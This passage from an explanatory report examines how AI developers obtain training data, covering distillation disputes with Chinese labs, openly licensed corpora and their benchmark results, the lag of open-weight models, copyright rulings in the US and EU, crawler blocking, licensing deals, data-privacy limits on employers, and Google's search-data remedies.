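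Anthropic published new figures that month and attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures for five of the seven. The figures cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
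|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the figure in the June letter, so the two should not be added together.

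China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's claims groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. When the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked Alibaba to comment on the June accusation, the company did not immediately answer. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime accusing Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the companies also objected in July that US claims about the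 model lacked evidence.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Ai2 used DeepSeek's outputs to train Olmo 3, and large developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The US companies object to competitors doing it on a large scale and against their terms of service. Their counts are detailed, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic decided who was behind each account, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The counts also don't show how many exchanges ended up in training data or how much they helped. Toner considers the evidence of distillation strong but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies are so close behind. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, apparently thought distillation mattered, because it banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow its progress, according to Stan (2026),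 in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

Sellers can make distillation harder. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect and 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. But a 90% cut in Alibaba's daily rate would still leave about 160,000 exchanges a day, enough to match the number of examples in DeepSeek's 2025 experiment in five days. After a 99% cut, it would take seven weeks. Those examples would be less useful without the reasoning, so hiding the reasoning may protect a company more than reducing the number of answers. Stricter limits also affect honest customers. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks under 0.1% of requests, but on a service with a billion daily requests, that could still mean up to a million a day.

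### Openly licensed collections

A developer that wants to avoid rivals' models and disputed web pages can use text whose owners allow anyone to copy it, or whose copyright has expired. The two largest collections came out in June 2025. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains just under 2 trillion tokens in many languages, including old books and newspapers, government documents, scientific papers and code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains about 8 terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources.

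The Common Pile contains less usable text than its raw size suggests. Almost two-thirds of the raw text is computer code, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded about 95% of that code because it was low quality or written in less common programming languages. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, and more than a third of what remained was patents. To train a model on a trillion tokens, the researchers used only part of the patents and repeated the best sources six times.

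They named the resulting 7-billion-parameter model Comma and compared it with older models of similar size that had also trained on a trillion tokens. They included Qwen3, a newer Alibaba model, to show what much more training achieves.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
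| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

So openly licensed text was enough to match 2023 models on average. Comma is good at programming and academic questions but weak on everyday life, probably because the collection contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. A second version trained on 2 trillion tokens scored 57.4, between Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model with similar training, although its training data had to repeat some sources 16 times.

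In a smaller experiment that better measures the data itself, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8, ahead of models trained on three other openly licensed collections (36.2 to 37.6) but behind one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages (43.7).

Langlais and colleagues trained two models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on Common Corpus. They consider the models comparable to others of their size, which is true for grammar. But the larger model did barely better than guessing on two tests that offered two options per question, scoring 53% on story understanding and 54% on everyday causes. A Google model of similar size scored 59% on both. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus alone is large enough only for small models.

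Both collections depend on correct licence information, which is hard to verify because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant. For this reason, Kandpal and colleagues left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers that Common Corpus relies on heavily. They also excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. This rules out most of the synthetic data that could have enlarged their collection.

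Open text can also partly replace workplace records. The filtered Common Pile includes 23 million discussion documents from open-source projects on GitHub, where programmers report bugs and review each other's changes. Spirit's archive, by comparison, had 43,170 pull requests. A competitor could build many software tasks from the GitHub discussions, but would find little in them about rescheduling a crew or negotiating with a fuel supplier.

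### Buying or recreating similar data

An exclusive contract covers only a particular dataset, so a vendor that has promised one laboratory sole use of 5,000 accounting tasks can ask the same accountants to write 5,000 different ones for the next customer. The vendor also keeps what it learned from the first job about writing instructions and catching mistakes. Toner describes Mercor as a major supplier to leading US laboratories, and Surge AI works for at least four large developers, so much of this experience is available to anyone who can pay. A theft from one vendor can also expose several customers' data, and Toner believes that developers could train advanced models on much of what hackers took from Mercor.

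Developers can hire experts when the owners of real records won't sell. Banks, for example, are unlikely to hand over the spreadsheets behind their clients' deals. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for similar work. At that rate, a ten-hour task costs $1,500, close to the $1,400 or so that Chinese buyers reportedly pay for a fully recorded work task.

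The cost of recreating data limits how much exclusivity is worth. If Spirit's tickets and pull requests yielded about 11,000 practice tasks, a competitor could commission the same number for roughly $15 million at the Chinese price. Google's archive would cost $10 million plus the work of turning records into tasks. Any saving is small for companies of this size, so Google mainly gains time. This comparison assumes that newly written tasks are as useful as real ones, which nobody has shown publicly. Experts tend to write tidy problems with sensible instructions, while real tickets are full of missing details and wrong guesses.

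Some data cannot be recreated at any price. No expert can write down what happened to a hospital's patients over 30 years, or the sensor readings that preceded thousands of engine failures. A competitor has to find another hospital or airline with similar records, so the data owner's advantage lasts longest where few organisations have them.

### The lag behind closed models

If these substitutes worked badly, models from companies without the leading laboratories' data should fall further behind. The usual check is to compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

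*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight release, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a combined measure that allows comparison over time. The lag is the number of days from that closed model's release to the release of the open model's weights.

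| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

The lag keeps growing until a better open model appears, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Across these releases, the lag has not widened steadily in more than two years. That is hard to reconcile with exclusive data giving its owners a years-long advantage in general ability.

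Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, similar to the gap in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, or because the tests leaked into their training data. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Both points suggest the real lag is longer than the table shows.

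None of these figures isolates the effect of data, because computing power and training methods differ too. US export rules restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Lawfare attributes a long delay in DeepSeek's V4 model to a failed attempt to train it on Chinese chips. Yet Amazon, which has plenty of chips and enormous private records, was further behind than Moonshot. Method, staff and priorities must therefore also matter a good deal.

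Open-weight developers also keep training data secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. The lag is therefore between companies that have different private datasets, and it cannot show what would happen to a company that had none.

Distillation makes the lag even harder to interpret. A short lag could mean that exclusive data adds little to a model's general ability. It could also mean that such data adds a lot, but that competitors recover much of the benefit within months by training on the model's answers. In the second case, a company that prevented distillation would extend its lead without buying more data.

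A change in the lag could be more informative than its size. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. The lag should then grow most on tasks where users provide many corrections, such as programming. A shortage of chips would be more likely to slow open-weight models on all kinds of tasks.

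## How law and contracts decide who may use training data

Most of the text a developer could use instead of someone else's private records is under copyright. Whether the developer may copy it depends on the country, how the developer got it, and sometimes a website's settings. Private records raise other problems, mainly under privacy law, confidentiality agreements and promises a company made when it collected the data.

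### Fair use in the United States

US law allows people to copy a copyrighted work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use with a new purpose, which judges call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded over seven million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use.

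In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for using pirated books to train Llama. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria found this use highly transformative and required the authors to win decisively on market harm. They lost because they had produced no evidence of that harm.

The judges disagreed on two points that matter for later cases. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate wrong, while Chhabria judged the downloading by its eventual purpose, training. Chhabria also thought a model could flood the market with competing books, and that authors with evidence of this would often win. Alsup dismissed that worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition for authors. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads Chhabria's opinion as meaning that such training is usually not fair use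 and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering".

Alsup's ruling never reached an appeal court because the parties settled. US law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 500,000 works in the case, Anthropic could have owed from $375 million to $75 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work according to AI Law Wiki, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

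The court gave final approval to the *Bartz v Anthropic* settlement on 20 July 2026. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports a claims rate of 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed. Even if the settlement survives, it sets no precedent on piracy or training.

Meta's case continues on the narrower issue of uploading. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system Meta used, normally uploads parts of a file to other users while downloading it. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that Meta argues any such uploading was part of a fair use. A developer could therefore win the claim over training and still owe damages for how it obtained the books.

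### The first ruling from an appeal court

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained the search engine in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

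A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judges' opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from the opinions, which nobody owns. The court still ruled against Ross over 2,243 headnotes because Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, in a product meant to replace Westlaw.

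The memos resemble modern post-training data because they pair questions with graded answers. A developer that builds practice tasks from a competitor's material in order to sell a competing product now faces a clear legal risk in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, the states this court covers. Most of the large AI cases are in California and New York, where judges don't have to follow this court's rulings. The court also stressed that Ross's system did not generate text.

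Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning will extend to generative AI. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger rule, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea. That objection is somewhat persuasive for one-sentence statements of law, but it would not help a developer that copied novels. Ross's product was closer in purpose to Westlaw than a general chatbot is, though lawyers who ask a chatbot legal questions may well use Westlaw less.

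On 2 December, the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court accepts few such requests.

The next major ruling may come from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies have asked the judge to rule without a trial that their training was fair use. In California, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a judge dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them try again. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) says judges are moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but are sharply divided on other issues.

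### The European opt-out

European Union law relies less on judges weighing factors case by case. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out should be machine-readable.

Rights holders cannot opt out of mining by universities and other research organisations for scientific research, so a university safety group may be allowed to copy pages that a company cannot. The group still needs lawful access to the pages, and this exception does not allow it to publish the copies.

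German courts have begun to define the limits of the mining exception. In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg ruled that a photo agency's opt-out, written in ordinary sentences in its website terms, was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place. Software now reads ordinary sentences easily, so a case about more recent copying could end differently. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. It held that the exception covers analysing a text but not storing it inside a model in recoverable form.

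The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish the summary of training content described earlier. In the official template, they must list the main public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

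Such a list probably includes large newspapers but usually leaves out small blogs, and authors cannot use it to look up a particular book. For licensed material, companies need only state whether they have made deals with rights holders, so the summaries reveal little about the private data that would most interest competitors. An opt-out also has no effect on copies that developers lawfully made before the owner added it.

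### How many sites block AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured restrictions on AI crawlers across 14,000 web domains used in three common training collections, including C4, a cleaned set of web text that Google made from Common Crawl in 2019. Between 2023 and 2024, sites that supplied about 5% of C4's tokens fully blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt. Among the most important and best maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so many site owners objected in their terms but not in robots.txt, where a crawler would find the objection.

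Blocking has since become common among news publishers. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked 100 leading US and British news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data, and 71% blocked at least one that fetches pages to answer users' questions. BuzzStream counted sites, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted tokens, so its figures don't measure how much of the whole web is now closed. Blocking has also become easier for ordinary sites. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for access.

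Unlike robots.txt, Cloudflare can refuse a crawler's request. TollBit, which sells paid access to crawlers, estimated that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. US law gives website owners little help against bots that do this. In December 2025 the judge in the New York cases ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not violate the law against bypassing access controls, and likened the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

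Website terms bind only those who agree to them. In January 2024 a California judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. A site that puts its pages behind a login has a much stronger contract claim, but it loses readers and search traffic.

Blocking crawlers most affects newcomers, archives and academics who obey the restrictions. A publisher that blocks crawlers to strengthen its position in negotiations with OpenAI may therefore also block researchers who want to check OpenAI's models for contamination.

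### What publishers now sell

Publishers that block crawlers can still sell access. Rob Kelly, a media podcaster who once ran a magazine licensing business, has recorded 99 content deals with AI companies. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, training was the emphasis in only about 40–50% of deals. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly's figures also count each deal equally, whatever its dollar value.

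Publishers increasingly sell material for retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles when a user asks a question. A developer needs only one copy of an article for training and may already have it, but answering questions about current news requires new articles, so publishers can keep charging. The 2025 rulings probably contributed to the shift too, since a company that expects to win on fair use has less reason to pay for training data.

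Some data sellers want customers as well as fees. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in the chatbot's answer that lets someone looking for a plumber ask for a quote. Others sell a continuous supply of new data. According to Radsch, Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI for its users' new posts, and tied the deals to its use of Google's cloud and to OpenAI's role as an advertising partner.

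### Whether payment favours rich companies

News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI is worth $250 million, or $50 million a year. A licence at that price would take 0.5% of annual revenue at a company with $10 billion and all of it at a start-up with $50 million. Settlements also favour large companies. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business, but a claim of that size would bankrupt most of its smaller competitors. If courts start to require licences for training, the companies that trained first and settled later may face less competition than if the rule had been clear from the start.

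Rights holders reply that developers also pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and that nobody expects chip makers to work for free so that start-ups can compete. This is a good argument. Free use of text would also take money from authors without doing much for competition, because the largest companies would still have the most computing power and the most users.

In court, the dispute is over lost licence fees. In a brief filed in the New York cases, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a robust market for training licences already exists and that judges should count harm to it. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees. Chhabria called the argument circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge one. The trial judge in the Ross case did count harm to a possible market for training data. The market becomes harder to dismiss as more companies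 sign deals, although some of them may be paying mainly to avoid lawsuits.

Collective licensing could lower the cost for small developers. Music services already use it. One organisation licenses millions of songs to them, and the fees can depend on revenue. Really Simple Licensing, a scheme launched in 2025, lets websites state machine-readable prices and join a collective that negotiates for them. It's too early to know whether large AI companies will pay through it. ProRata promises publishers a share of revenue from AI answers but, as far as Kelly knew, had not yet paid them.

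Alsup's ruling also allows a cheaper route, which is to buy and scan used books. If each book costs $10 to buy and scan, or 1/300 of what Anthropic agreed to pay per pirated work, a lawful library of a million books would cost $10 million. Openly licensed collections cost even less. Neither route provides today's news or a company's internal records.

### What an employer may sell

US employers usually own the copyright in what staff write as part of their jobs, and own the servers that hold it. No general federal privacy law stops them from selling it, but contracts and narrower laws limit what they can sell.

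Bankruptcy law protects customers' personal data better than employees' data. A bankrupt company that promised not to sell its customers' personal details can normally sell them only after a court has considered the breach of that promise, with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. The law defines these details as information that people gave to buy something for personal, family or household purposes. Employees' messages and payroll records fall outside this definition, which helps explain why Spirit Airlines' flight attendants had to object in court to the sale of theirs.

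California gives customers and employees of larger businesses the right to see their data, to have much of it deleted and to opt out of its sale. Hospitals and health insurers must follow federal rules on medical records, which let them share records after removing 18 kinds of identifier or after an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has warned companies that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete users' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

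Employers in the EU need a lawful reason for each use of personal data. A new use, such as training someone else's AI, must be compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data. They can seldom rely on consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Staff and customers can ask what data a company holds about them and object to its use. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, also has a say over technology that can monitor employees.

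A company's archive also contains material from outsiders. When a supplier emails an airline, the airline owns the copy it received, but the supplier normally keeps the copyright. The email may also quote prices that the airline promised to keep secret. Anyone who buys the archive therefore gets the airline's rights, along with any copyright or confidentiality problems in the outsiders' material.

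Removing names from a dataset removes only some of the legal limits on its use. In the EU, records with codes in place of names remain personal data for anyone who can reasonably reverse the codes. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same records may be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. Privacy law could therefore still bind a seller but not the buyer. Removing names also does not affect trade secret or copyright protection.

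Anonymizing the data also doesn't give staff any say over its sale, and they can still lose work to an agent trained on it. Unions can bargain over such uses of data. In their 2023 contract, Hollywood screenwriters preserved the right to argue that studios may not use their scripts to train AI. Most office workers have no comparable agreement.

### Competition law and Google's search data

Copyright and privacy law look at one use of one dataset. Radsch argues that competition authorities make a similar mistake when they examine one product market at a time. The paper sorts AI data into four categories:

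- a company's own records and its users' data
- data that it licenses from others
- public material that it collects from the web
- synthetic data.

The paper also identifies three ways a company can have power over this data: it can hold an archive, set the terms on which others get access, and run products that keep producing new data. Google does all three. It trains models on YouTube videos, tells other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms, and puts the resulting models into products whose users generate more data.

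The framework helps researchers find where to look, since a merger or licence may seem harmless in each market separately. It doesn't measure how much advantage any of these layers provides. Radsch acknowledges that some scholars expect little lasting dominance because competitors can use other data instead.

A US court has already ordered Google to share some of its data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale. He instead banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some of its data on users' queries and clicks, but not its advertising data. A technical committee will help set privacy safeguards, and the remedies last six years.

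AI companies that offer search could qualify for the data, so the order may help OpenAI as well as small search engines. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing until the appeal is over. If Google wins, competitors may get no data. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

Even full compliance might change little if Allcott and colleagues are right that Google leads more because of habit and default settings than because of data. In that case, the ban on exclusive deals could matter more than access to the data. Data may matter more for a new AI search product, which starts with far fewer past queries than Bing.

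Sharing search data also conflicts with privacy, because rare queries are both the most useful to a competitor and the most likely to identify someone. The EU faces the same problem with its Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to give other search engines anonymised query and click data on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google should do so and whether chatbot providers qualify to receive the data.

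### Letting owners keep control

Most organisations keep their private data rather than sell it. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives two reasons. A seller of data hands over a copy, so each buyer can become a competing seller and push the price down. One dataset can also serve many purposes, and the owner can seldom charge for all of them.

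The proposed solution is attribution-based control, in which data owners can decide which of an AI system's answers their data supports, and users can decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. A hospital might let the system use its records to answer questions from doctors but not from insurers, and earn a fee for each use. The institute wants US government agencies to fund the system as they once funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

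The simplest way to keep sources separate is retrieval, since the model stops using a document once its owner withdraws it. A more ambitious method, which Ai2 tested in 2025 with FlexOlmo, gives each owner a separate part of the model. Each owner trains an "expert" module on its own machines and contributes the module instead of the data. Anyone running the combined model can switch that expert off. Adding the experts improved average scores by 41% over a model trained only on the shared public data. The researchers used stand-ins for private collections, so they didn't test whether real hospitals or banks would take part.

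| Part of the proposal | What developers have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from an owner's documents | Commercial products do this every day | A fair way to price each document's contribution |
| Separate modules for separate owners | FlexOlmo, with up to 37 billion parameters | Use by real owners of private data |
| Secure enclaves that hide data in use | The test of a small Google model with hidden prompts | The same for models that need many chips |
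| Mathematical proof that a computation ran correctly | Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model, each taking up to 15 minutes | Enough speed for ordinary use |

The institute acknowledges that nobody has assembled the parts into one system. It is too optimistic when it compares the computing burden of these technologies to that of ordinary web encryption. The comparison is fair for enclaves, which need little extra computing, but proofs can take minutes for an answer that normally takes seconds, and computing directly on encrypted data is also very slow for large models.

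Royalties for training data are harder to divide than royalties for music. A radio station knows which song it played, but a model answering a medical question draws on one hospital's records and also on grammar, arithmetic and general medicine learned from millions of other sources. There is no agreed method for dividing the credit among them. A royalty system would also not settle who owns the data, so an employer could contribute its staff's messages and collect the fees.

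The system also would not prevent distillation. A competitor that had already trained on enough of the model's answers would keep some of what the model learned from a hospital's records, even after the hospital stopped contributing.
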